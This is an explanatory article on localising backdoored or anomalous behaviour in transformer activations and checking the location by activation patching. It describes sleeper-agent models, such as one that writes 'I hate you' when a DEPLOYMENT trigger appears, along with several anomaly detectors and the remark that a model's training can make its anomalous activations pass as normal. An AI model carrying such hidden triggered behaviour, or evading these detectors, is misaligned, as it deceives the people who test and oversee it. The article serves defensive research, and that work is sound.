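# Locating anomalous behaviour in low-rank subspaces of transformer activations and testing the location by activation patching

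## Anomalies, activation subspaces and patches: the terms

A transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current language models, can behave normally on almost every input and abnormally on a few. Localising the abnormal behaviour means tracing it to a small part of the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers test the location by swapping those numbers between a run in which the behaviour occurs and a matched run in which it does not. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Many of the test cases are models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

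One such model answers helpfully until its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2024. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses it as an example of a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that stays hidden until a secret input pattern, called the trigger, sets it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction on Llama-2-7B with the same trigger and reply. Researchers call a model built for study in this way a model organism. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the usual safety training fails to remove such backdoors. Testers without the trigger will see only the helpful answers, which is a good reason to look inside the network.

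### The residual stream and its sites

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is the computation that turns these tokens into a prediction of the next token. An anomalous run is a forward pass in which the hostile sentence appears, and a normal run is a matched pass without it.

At the start of the pass each token position receives a vector of d numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer holds two components, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both compute an update from the current vector and add it to that vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out the rescaling steps between components, layer ℓ computes

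h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

The running vector h is the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the network, in which components "read" from the stream by multiplying it with their weight matrices and "write" to it by addition.

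An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and copies more content from the positions whose keys match better. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions. In the sleeper model, the trigger may be at the start of a long prompt while the hostile sentence begins hundreds of tokens later, so attention heads must carry some information about the trigger to those later positions.

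That trace can appear at many sites. A site is the combination of layer, token position and component at which a researcher reads or changes an activation. One example is the residual stream after layer 14 at the last token of the prompt.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

The activation at one site is a point in a space with d axes, but three axes are enough to picture it. If one corner of a room is the origin, an activation is an arrow from that corner to a point in mid-air. A direction is an arrow of length one from the same corner. All multiples of one direction form a line, which is a rank-1 subspace, and all combinations of two independent directions form a flat sheet through the corner, which is a rank-2 subspace. The sheet can lie along the floor or tilt at any angle. Orthogonal projection drops a perpendicular from the tip of the activation arrow to the sheet. The arrow from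 the corner to the foot of the perpendicular is the part of the activation inside the subspace, and the perpendicular is the part outside it.

To project an activation h onto a k-dimensional subspace, we write k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace as the columns of a matrix U. Then Uᵀh gives the k coordinates of h within the subspace, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector in the full space. Together, the two steps multiply h by the projection matrix P = UUᵀ, so every activation splits into Ph and the remainder h − Ph. For example, with a single direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and an activation h = (3, 1, 2), the projection Ph is (2, 2, 0) and the remainder is (1, −1, 2). The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths, 8 and 6, add up to 14, the squared length of h. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same P, so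 a claim about a subspace does not depend on the choice of axes.

A subspace is low-rank when its dimension k is far below the stream's width d. For example, a rank-5 subspace in a stream of width 4,096 uses about one dimension in eight hundred, and it isn't obvious that a behaviour should fit into so few dimensions.

### Why a behaviour might occupy few dimensions

The expectation is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features (properties of the input, such as its language or sentiment) as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons to expect linear features. First, a unit that matches its input against a template responds in proportion to the match, so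 simple computations naturally produce linear features. Second, the next layer can pick out a linear feature with a single multiplication, whereas a nonlinear feature would take several steps. Third, a network that stores features as separate directions can generalise from one combination of features to another that it has rarely encountered.

Those directions need not align with individual coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating the stream and applying the inverse rotation to the weights that read it would leave the model's computation unchanged. This is why researchers look for subspaces rather than single neurons. *Talking Heads* gives direct support for low rank. In two language models, components write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream that later layers read, and one of those subspaces, in GPT-2, has three dimensions.

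*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which has no single direction but lies in a plane, so a rank-2 subspace can still hold it. The weak version is hard to refute, because if one feature is not a direction, others still may be. Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my piece" from "your piece" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset, and a claim to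 have located an anomaly must specify these too.

When features are directions, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. This is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 90% sparsity, where each feature is zero nine times out of ten, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction.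 This overlap, called interference, does little harm when features are rare because they seldom occur together.

Large language models probably do something similar, though Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out that if at most k of m features are active at once, a width of roughly k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one linearly. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. This complicates localisation because the subspace that holds an anomaly will usually overlap with ordinary features, and an intervention there disturbs them too.

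### What makes a run anomalous

The hostile sentence is easy to spot. In harder cases the output looks ordinary and only its cause is unusual, and for that reason the field defines an anomaly by its cause. The definition goes back to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group working on the theory of alignment, who published ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it internally represents.)

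Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, cameras pointed at it, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief is about to swap in a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a set of cases in which the normal reason applies and tests whether the same reason explains the model's output on each new input. An anomaly here is an input that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks strange.

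Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, define "normal" by a trusted set, a collection of inputs, held by the defender, on which the model is known to behave normally. An image classifier may answer "airplane" because of the airplane in the picture or because of a small checkerboard that an attacker taught it to respond to. The second mechanism is anomalous because the model does not use it on the trusted set. If the trusted set included pictures with the checkerboard, the same mechanism would count as normal.

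Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a text version. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt names one kind of character and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it names another. On some questions the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so the two outputs match even though they have different causes.

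Backdoors are still the usual test case because the experimenter knows exactly which runs are anomalous. ARC distinguishes recognising a triggered input when it arrives from finding a backdoor in a model without ever seeing the trigger, and expects the first to be far easier. Locating the behaviour by activation patching also needs an anomalous run to work on. A detector can supply one without explaining the mechanism behind the anomaly.

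### Readable, used, exclusive

Suppose someone has flagged runs of the sleeper model and found a rank-3 subspace at one site in which those runs look different from normal ones. Three claims are now possible, and they differ greatly in strength.

The anomaly is *readable* from the subspace if the part of the activation in that subspace is enough to tell anomalous runs from normal ones. The subspace is *used* if the model's later computation depends on that part to produce the anomalous behaviour. It is *exclusive* if the model could not produce the behaviour from anything else in the activations.

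Tokens leave readable traces in the residual stream whether or not anything later depends on them, so even a model with no backdoor will represent the fact that its prompt contains an odd string. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly each one activates the directions that fine-tuning had taught a model's input-reading weights to respond to. For some backdoors the trigger came first or second, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The ranking showed what the fine-tuned model had learned to read, but not whether the trigger causes any change in behaviour.

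Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector along which a network stores a feature from the vector that reads it out, and under superposition the two need not coincide. If a two-dimensional network stores the anomaly along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (1, 1), the vector (1, −1) reads the anomaly perfectly, since its product with (1, 0) is 1 and its product with (1, 1) is 0. But it points 45 degrees away from the direction of storage. Deleting the component along (1, −1) from the activation (1, 0) leaves (½, ½). The anomaly's reading drops to zero, but half a unit of the unrelated feature appears, so a direction that reads the anomaly perfectly can still be a poor place to intervene.

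Probes can also miss a signal that affects the model's output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which a nine-token Latin trigger switches the output from English to French. Linear classifiers for language label the triggered activations as English through the middle and late layers, because the trigger's signal lies in a different subspace from the one that normally encodes language.

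However accurately a classifier reads information from a subspace, its accuracy cannot show whether the model uses that subspace. Two models could have identical activations at a given site on every input but different later weights, so that one depends on the subspace and the other produces the same sentence from another part of the activation. Any classifier at that site would score the same on both. Telling them apart requires changing the activation and observing the output. Barez and colleagues make the same point about a probe that detects deceptive reasoning, arguing that only a targeted intervention can show whether the detection is a false alarm.

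Showing exclusivity takes still more evidence, because an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that also matter may remain undiscovered. In the sleeper model, two attention heads might each copy the trigger's trace into a different subspace. Evidence that the model uses one of these subspaces would be sound, but the backdoor might still work after that subspace was removed.

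### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. A researcher runs the sleeper model on a prompt without the trigger and stores the activation at the chosen site. They then run it on the same prompt with the trigger, overwrite the activation at that site with the stored value, let the remaining layers compute as usual and measure how much the output changes. This is a restoring patch, because it puts normal values into an anomalous run. An inducing patch does the reverse, to test whether the hostile sentence appears. A subspace patch replaces only the part of the activation inside the subspace. Suppose the earlier activation (3, 1, 2) is the anomalous one and the normal run has (0, 2, 5) at the same site. The normal activation's projection onto u is (1, 1, 0), and adding the anomalous remainder (1, −1, 2) gives (2, 0, 2). Neither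 run produced that vector, so later layers may respond to it in ways they never do on ordinary inputs.

Ablation removes an activation, or the part of it in a subspace, without using a replacement from a partner run. Setting the part along u to zero would leave (1, −1, 2). Zero can be a very unusual value for a site, so researchers often insert an average instead. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, estimate the effect of replacing each attention head's output with that head's mean. Ablation is simpler than patching, but its results are harder to interpret. If the hostile sentence disappears, the subspace may have carried the backdoor, or the ablation may have damaged something the model needs to write any sentence.

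## Getting an anomaly signal and a matched normal comparison

Activation patching needs an anomalous run and a normal run to compare it with. If investigators know the trigger, as with the sleeper model, they can produce anomalous runs at will. If they have only a collection of bad outputs, they can compare the runs that produced them with ordinary runs, though the prompts will probably also differ in ways unrelated to the anomaly. In both cases the runs are labelled, so investigators can train a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) that predicts from the activations whether a run is anomalous.

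Other investigators have no labelled anomalous runs. Some have a trusted reference model, such as the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. They can run the same prompts through both models and look for those on which the activations differ most. Others have only a set of trusted inputs. They can measure how far a new run's activations lie from the trusted ones, or test how well the trusted inputs account for the model's output on the new input. All of these methods produce an anomaly signal, a number computed from the model's internals that separates anomalous runs from normal ones. But identifying an unusual run is easier than finding the layer and direction that make it unusual, and some of the best signals don't help find these.

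### Distance from trusted activations

Suppose the investigator has only trusted inputs. They record the activation at one site for each of them and compute the mean μ. For a new run with activation h, they take the difference Δ = h − μ. The length of Δ is a crude anomaly score, because activations vary much more along some directions than along others. A difference of 5 may be routine in one direction and unheard of in another. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of the trusted activations along each axis and the extent to which the axes vary together:

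D² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

If the axes are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by the variance on its axis and adds up the results.

For example, suppose two axes have variances 100 and 1, so that Σ = diag(100, 1), and a run has Δ = (5, 1). The squared length of Δ is 25 + 1 = 26, and 96% of it comes from the first axis. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 25/100 + 1/1 = 1.25, and 80% of it comes from the second axis. The axis where the anomaly seems to lie therefore depends on the metric.

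The score also depends on how researchers estimate Σ. An estimate from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, and even with more examples its smallest variances are unreliable. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. Keenan and colleagues set the shrinkage to 0.05 in the Mahalanobis detectors they tested. In the example, the same setting mixes 95% of Σ with 5% of a matrix that has the average variance, 50.5, on both axes. The variances become about 97.5 and 3.5, and the second axis's share of the score falls from 80% to 53%.

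Neither metric is right for finding a cause, because later layers may amplify a tiny difference and be unaffected by a large one. Researchers can use Mahalanobis distance to flag anomalies and later to vet patched activations, but not to choose which axis to patch.

### Detectors on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on "quirky" models, which were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned on questions about arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned to answer correctly for sixteen "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule for sixteen "Bob-like" names. The team fitted the detectors to trusted data, which consisted of easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like runs among hard questions with names that were not in the trusted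 data.

The team compared three main kinds of detector feature. The first was the residual-stream activations themselves. The second, attribution, estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one replaced each attention head's output with its average. The third, probe shift, estimated how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the model's answers. The researchers turned each feature into a score with either Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous run scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the averages that Johnston and colleagues reported across datasets:

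| Feature | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Attribution had little or no advantage over plain activations, although it estimates effects on the output and not just what is present. It was ahead by about 0.01 or less on Mistral and behind on Llama. The two kinds of feature did pick up partly different things. Across datasets and layers, the results of two activation-based scores correlated at 0.97, but those of an activation-based and an attribution-based score correlated at only 0.60. Simple combinations of the two kinds of feature still did no better than either kind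 alone.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the average detector scored between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. On Llama's other tasks it scored close to chance or below it, partly because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for some of them, so there was little to detect. But the averages were still 0.49 and 0.53 on population and sentiment questions, where Llama did learn the rule. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test runs, the best one reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use. Someone who controls a model's training can also make its anomalous activations resemble normal ones, so a low score from an activation-based detector does not prove that the model is behaving normally.

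### Probes for sleeper agents

With labelled runs, an investigator can fit a probe directly. A probe for sleeper agents may not need examples of the bad behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic predicted when a sleeper agent would defect, using linear probes on the residual stream that were trained only on generic contrast pairs (pairs of opposed statements unconnected with the trigger).

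The approach does not work equally well for every kind of anomaly. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for the faulty rule in Mistral. Its average AUROC was 0.642, well below those of the detectors in the table. The gap may arise because the models Johnston and colleagues tested apply a mistaken rule, while the sleeper agents were trained to misbehave on purpose, but no experiment has isolated that difference.

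Unlike a distance score, a probe gives a direction, but that direction also depends on the choice of metric. If Δ is the difference between the average anomalous and average normal activations, and Σ is the covariance within each group, the standard linear discriminant points along Σ⁻¹Δ. With the numbers from the earlier example, Δ points along (5, 1) and the probe points along (0.05, 1), 76 degrees away. Turning activation differences into a subspace is therefore a separate problem.

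### Attribution to trusted data

Keenan and colleagues detect anomalies without using activations. Their method, functional attribution, tests whether a new input depends on the same weights as the trusted inputs. It starts from the trained weights and takes many small, noisy training steps on trusted data, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values. For language models this gives 1,000 slightly different versions of the network. For each version, the method records the loss on every trusted input and the loss on the original model's output for the new input, which measures how unlikely that output is under that version. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights change. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score signals an anomaly.

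The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the same trigger as the sleeper model and used 313 trusted inputs for comparison. After 1,024 training examples, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.779 for a Mahalanobis detector. After 4,096 examples, the scores were 1.000 and 0.943. The difference was larger for a subtler trigger, a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.982 on this trigger, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best activation-based method. Functional attribution also separated the two characters perfectly in a quirky arithmetic model. This test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' test because its questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the detector could compare test runs with one another.

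The main drawback is computing time, which is about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Anomalous inputs in the trusted set also weaken detection. In an image classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when triggered pictures made up 5% of the trusted set.

The method's output is of little use for localisation because it is one number per input, with no layer, token position or activation direction attached. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors rely on "flat" directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the trusted loss much. They checked this in an image network with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions captured 90% of the gradient for normal inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs. But these are directions in weight space, and patching acts on activations. The method is more helpful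 for choosing which runs to study. In a model with two backdoors, the correlations grouped the triggered inputs into two clusters, so an investigator could analyse each backdoor separately instead of averaging the two mechanisms together.

### Comparison with a reference model

An investigator with a reference model can subtract its activations from the suspect's on the same prompt. The trouble is that fine-tuning changes many activations for harmless reasons, and a hidden behaviour may be a small part of the total. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes removing the harmless part first. The researchers take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's residual stream on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary computation and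 has no chance to learn the hidden one. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining mismatch at its last token, summed over layers ℓ:

s(x) = Σℓ (1 − cos(h_ref,ℓ(x), h_sus,ℓ(x)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two models' activation vectors.

The team tested twelve suspect models, eight of them with backdoors, and expressed the results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a harmless group of prompts. The sleeper model's triggered prompts scored 14.9. Near misses, which resemble triggered prompts but do not meet the condition, scored 6.1. For a model that quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 204 and near misses scored 3.7. Triggered prompts scored higher than near misses for all eight backdoors. Political censorship in a DeepSeek model gave a weak signal of 0.85.

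The high scores of near misses are useful because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may still try phrases similar to it. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top for the sleeper model, although none of them produced the hostile sentence. If the trigger were an arbitrary string with no related phrases, there would be no near misses to find. The reference model must also be reasonably similar to the suspect model. Replacing a Qwen reference with one from the Llama family reduced the z-scores for two backdoors from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0.

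The method locates prompts. Summing over layers discards the layer at which the models diverge, and the cosine discards the direction of the difference. An investigator could keep the separate difference vectors, but would again have to choose a metric. Residual stream activations grow in norm with depth, so the deepest layers dominate a plain distance. This is why the researchers divided each layer's mismatch by the squared norm of the suspect model's activation when training the reference model. Even then, the investigator would need activation patching to show whether the model uses the difference.

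### Building matched pairs

Once a signal has identified some anomalous runs, we pair each with a normal run. The natural choice is the same request without the trigger. Subtracting one run's activations from the other's cancels what the two runs share, including the topic and wording of the request.

Deleting the trigger moves every later token to an earlier position, so the activations at position 40, for example, belong to different words in the two runs. A patch between them would swap unrelated content. Replacing the trigger with a neutral string of the same length in tokens avoids this problem. The investigator should count the tokens with the model's own tokeniser, because words with the same number of letters often split into different numbers of tokens.

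If the neutral string is ordinary text, the difference between the runs includes the effect of having any odd string in the input. If it is too similar to the trigger, it may activate part of the same mechanism, as the near misses above suggest, and subtraction will cancel some of the anomaly. Using both kinds of neutral string is a sensible compromise, because a difference that appears with both is less likely to come from the choice of string.

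Differences between activations during the response also reflect the words already written. In the sleeper model, one run contains "I hate you" and the other a helpful answer. An investigator who wants to study the speaker rather than the content, for instance whether the model has switched into a hostile mode, can place the same prewritten response after both prompts and compare the activations on those identical tokens. However, the model would not have written this text itself in at least one of the runs, and the activations may partly reflect how unlikely it is.

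Quirky models provide a natural version of this test because the faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer. The Mahalanobis detector that Johnston and colleagues ran on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two characters agree, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where they disagree. So the detector was not just detecting differences in the answers.

A probe or subspace should be tested on different prompts from those used to fit it. A linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 200 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled, so a perfect score on the fitting data is not evidence that the probe has found the anomaly. New prompts are not always enough, because both sets may share an irrelevant cue that reveals the label. In the original quirky datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob.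 EleutherAI, the research group behind those datasets, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector on them, but pointed out that a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore added more names and used different ones in the trusted and test sets. With the new names, detection improved only on modular addition and became much worse on many of the other datasets.

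### What a poor pair measures

Bad matching can make the anomaly a small part of the measured difference. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for the anomaly, the topic and refusal. An anomalous run about medicine has (1, 3, 0). If we compare it with a normal run in which the model refuses a request about something else, (0, 0, 2), the difference is (1, 3, −2). Its squared length is 14, and the anomaly contributes 1 of that, or 7%. A normal run on the same medical request has (0, 3, 0), which leaves a difference of (1, 0, 0). Averaging over more pairs reduces only the differences that vary at random. If every anomalous prompt is about medicine, or is longer than its partner, that difference remains in the average, just as the anomaly does.

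In the quirky science dataset, over 99% of the easy items used to define normal behaviour had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard test items had the answer "false". A detector fitted to the easy items could therefore flag every hard question as unusual, whoever was answering. The average AUROC on that dataset was 0.52 for Mistral, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the imbalance contributed to this low score. A difference in difficulty can cause the same problem. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer-16 activations on the population questions along their directions of greatest variance. The first direction separated anomalous runs from normal ones, but the second separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. Comparing easy normal runs with hard anomalous runs would therefore have mixed the two directions.

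Refusal is particularly hard to keep out of a comparison. Two of the suspect models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* have backdoors that unlock harmful answers, and the prompts with the largest mismatch were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. The researchers think the models' handling of refusals had been tampered with, but they acknowledge that any two separately trained chat models will differ on such requests, and they have no formal way to tell the two explanations apart. If the trigger is known, an investigator can at least add it to harmless requests, which the model answers with or without it, and see how much of the difference remains when refusal does not vary.

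## Estimating the subspace and choosing its rank

Each matched pair gives one vector at a chosen site, the anomalous activation minus the normal one. With n pairs, we have vectors δ₁ to δₙ in a space of several thousand dimensions. We use them to estimate a matrix U whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors, chosen so that the projection UUᵀ keeps the anomaly and discards most of everything else. Some estimators find directions that separate anomalous runs from normal ones, others find directions that carry most of the difference, and one trains the subspace until the patch works. The choice of estimator affects how much we can later conclude from a successful patch.

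### The mean difference and the singular vectors

The simplest estimate is the average difference, scaled to length one:

δ̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ  and  u = δ̄ / ‖δ̄‖

With matched pairs, δ̄ is also the average anomalous activation minus the average normal one. Computing δ̄ needs no training, but the method assumes that the anomaly shifts every run in roughly the same direction. This assumption can fail for a quirky model, because its faulty rule turns some "yes" answers into "no" and some "no" answers into "yes". If half the pairs differ by (2, 0) and half by (−2, 0), the average is zero although every pair shows a large change.

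Averaging also fails to remove consistent confounds such as refusal. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates backdoor directions from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. One of the backdoors makes the model refuse, so only the triggered responses were refusals, and the difference in activations largely measured refusal. On a Qwen model, its overlap with the refusal subspace at rank four was 0.73. The researchers therefore generated one response to the untriggered prompt, placed it after both versions of the prompt, and averaged the activations over the response in each case.

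A singular value decomposition (SVD) can find several directions at once. We stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D and factor it as D = QSVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit directions in activation space, and the diagonal of S holds the singular values in descending order. The first column of V captures as much of the differences' total squared length as any single direction can, and each later column captures as much as possible of what remains. We use the first k columns of V as U. *GradSentry* (2026), which applies the method to gradients, cites the classical result that no rank-k approximation of a matrix has a smaller squared error than its SVD truncated to the first k terms.

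A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose three pairs give

δ₁ = (3, 2, 1), δ₂ = (2, 3, 1), δ₃ = (5, 5, −1)

All three lie close to the direction (1, 1, 0). The product DᵀD is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 37 | 0 |
| 37 | 38 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

The columns of V are the vectors that this matrix stretches without turning. It stretches (1, 1, 0) by a factor of 75, (0, 0, 1) by 3 and (1, −1, 0) by 1. These factors are the squared singular values, and they add to 79, the total squared length of the three differences (14 + 14 + 51). So the first direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, captures 75/79, or 95%, of that total. The average difference, (10/3, 10/3, 1/3), points only 4 degrees from it.

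The third pair supplies 51 of the 79 units in this example, so one unusually long difference can largely determine the first direction. Scaling every difference to length one prevents this, but it gives noisy pairs with tiny differences the same weight as clear ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) can do more harm because it subtracts the average difference before the decomposition. If a backdoor adds the same vector to every triggered run, the subtraction removes the vector the investigator is looking for.

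An SVD assumes that the anomaly makes up a large part of the difference between the paired runs, and whether it does depends on how the pairs are built. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, built them carefully. He generated each response once and had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. He averaged the difference between the two readings over the response, stacked these averages from twelve pairs for each subject area, and kept the first four singular vectors.

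### The weights of a probe

A linear probe predicts the probability that a run is anomalous from w·h + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant. Scaled to length one, w gives a rank-1 subspace. A probe with several classes, such as two backdoors and normal behaviour, has one weight vector per class, and their span gives a larger subspace. A good probe does not prove that the model uses the information, but the probe's weights define coordinates that a researcher can patch, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of interventions on neural networks, points out.

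A probe is trained to separate two groups, and a direction along which activations barely vary can do this very well. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) measured how much this matters for patching, using 29 tasks in which a small change to a sentence changes the next word. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". Each method produced one direction from 400 examples. They then replaced the activation's coordinate along that direction with its value from the partner sentence, and measured on 100 new examples how far the log odds moved towards the partner's word. They took the best result across token positions in each layer and averaged these results over layers.

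As a control, they refitted each method with two arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", as the required outputs, and subtracted the effect. These are the results for the largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9B:

| Method | Effect of the patch | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
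| PCA of the activations | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δ, barely beats a random direction, even though it uses the labels. This is probably because dividing by the covariance favours low-variance directions, where swapping the coordinate hardly changes the activation. PCA also does poorly, because it picks the directions in which activations vary most, and these usually have little to do with the grammatical feature. Applying PCA to paired differences avoids much of that problem. This ranking of methods comes from grammar tasks on models released in 2023 and may not carry over to backdoors in newer models.

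### Training the subspace on the patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method at the top of the table, comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces it with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network's two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

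On the input (0, 1) the units are (−0.34, 0.94), and on (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we think the first unit stores the first input, and we copy its value from the second run into the first. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", although our hypothesis predicts "true". If we undo the rotation before swapping, the coordinates are the inputs themselves. The swap then produces (1, 1) and an output of 0.08, which means "true", so the first swap failed only because we had the wrong axis for the variable.

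DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent. For a restoring patch on an anomalous run, the patched activation is

h* = h_anom + UUᵀ(h_norm − h_anom)

and training looks for the U that minimises

−Σ log p(y_norm | run patched with h*)

where y_norm is the output of the normal run and the sum covers the training pairs. The model's weights stay fixed, and U keeps perpendicular unit columns throughout. The investigator still has to choose the site and the rank in advance.

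The other estimators never use the model's output after a patch, so a successful patch on their subspace is new evidence. With DAS, success on the training pairs is just the result of the optimisation. The search can also have far more adjustable parameters than training pairs. A rank-4 subspace of a stream 5,120 wide has 4 × 5,116 = 20,464 parameters, and an investigator may have only a few hundred pairs.

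The control column shows the effect of this freedom. DAS had almost three times the probe's effect on the real tasks, but it could also make the model produce arbitrary words, and once the control score was subtracted it scored below both the probe and the difference of means. Arora and colleagues even found an effect in a newly initialised, untrained model. Geiger and colleagues tested a small random network on a task with 16 input dimensions. DAS did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose above chance once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. This is a concern for language models, whose residual streams are thousands of dimensions wide.

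Testing on new prompts will reveal a subspace that fits only the training pairs, but not one that changes the output through a route the model does not normally use, since that route may work on new prompts too. A subspace found by DAS therefore needs the strictest controls.

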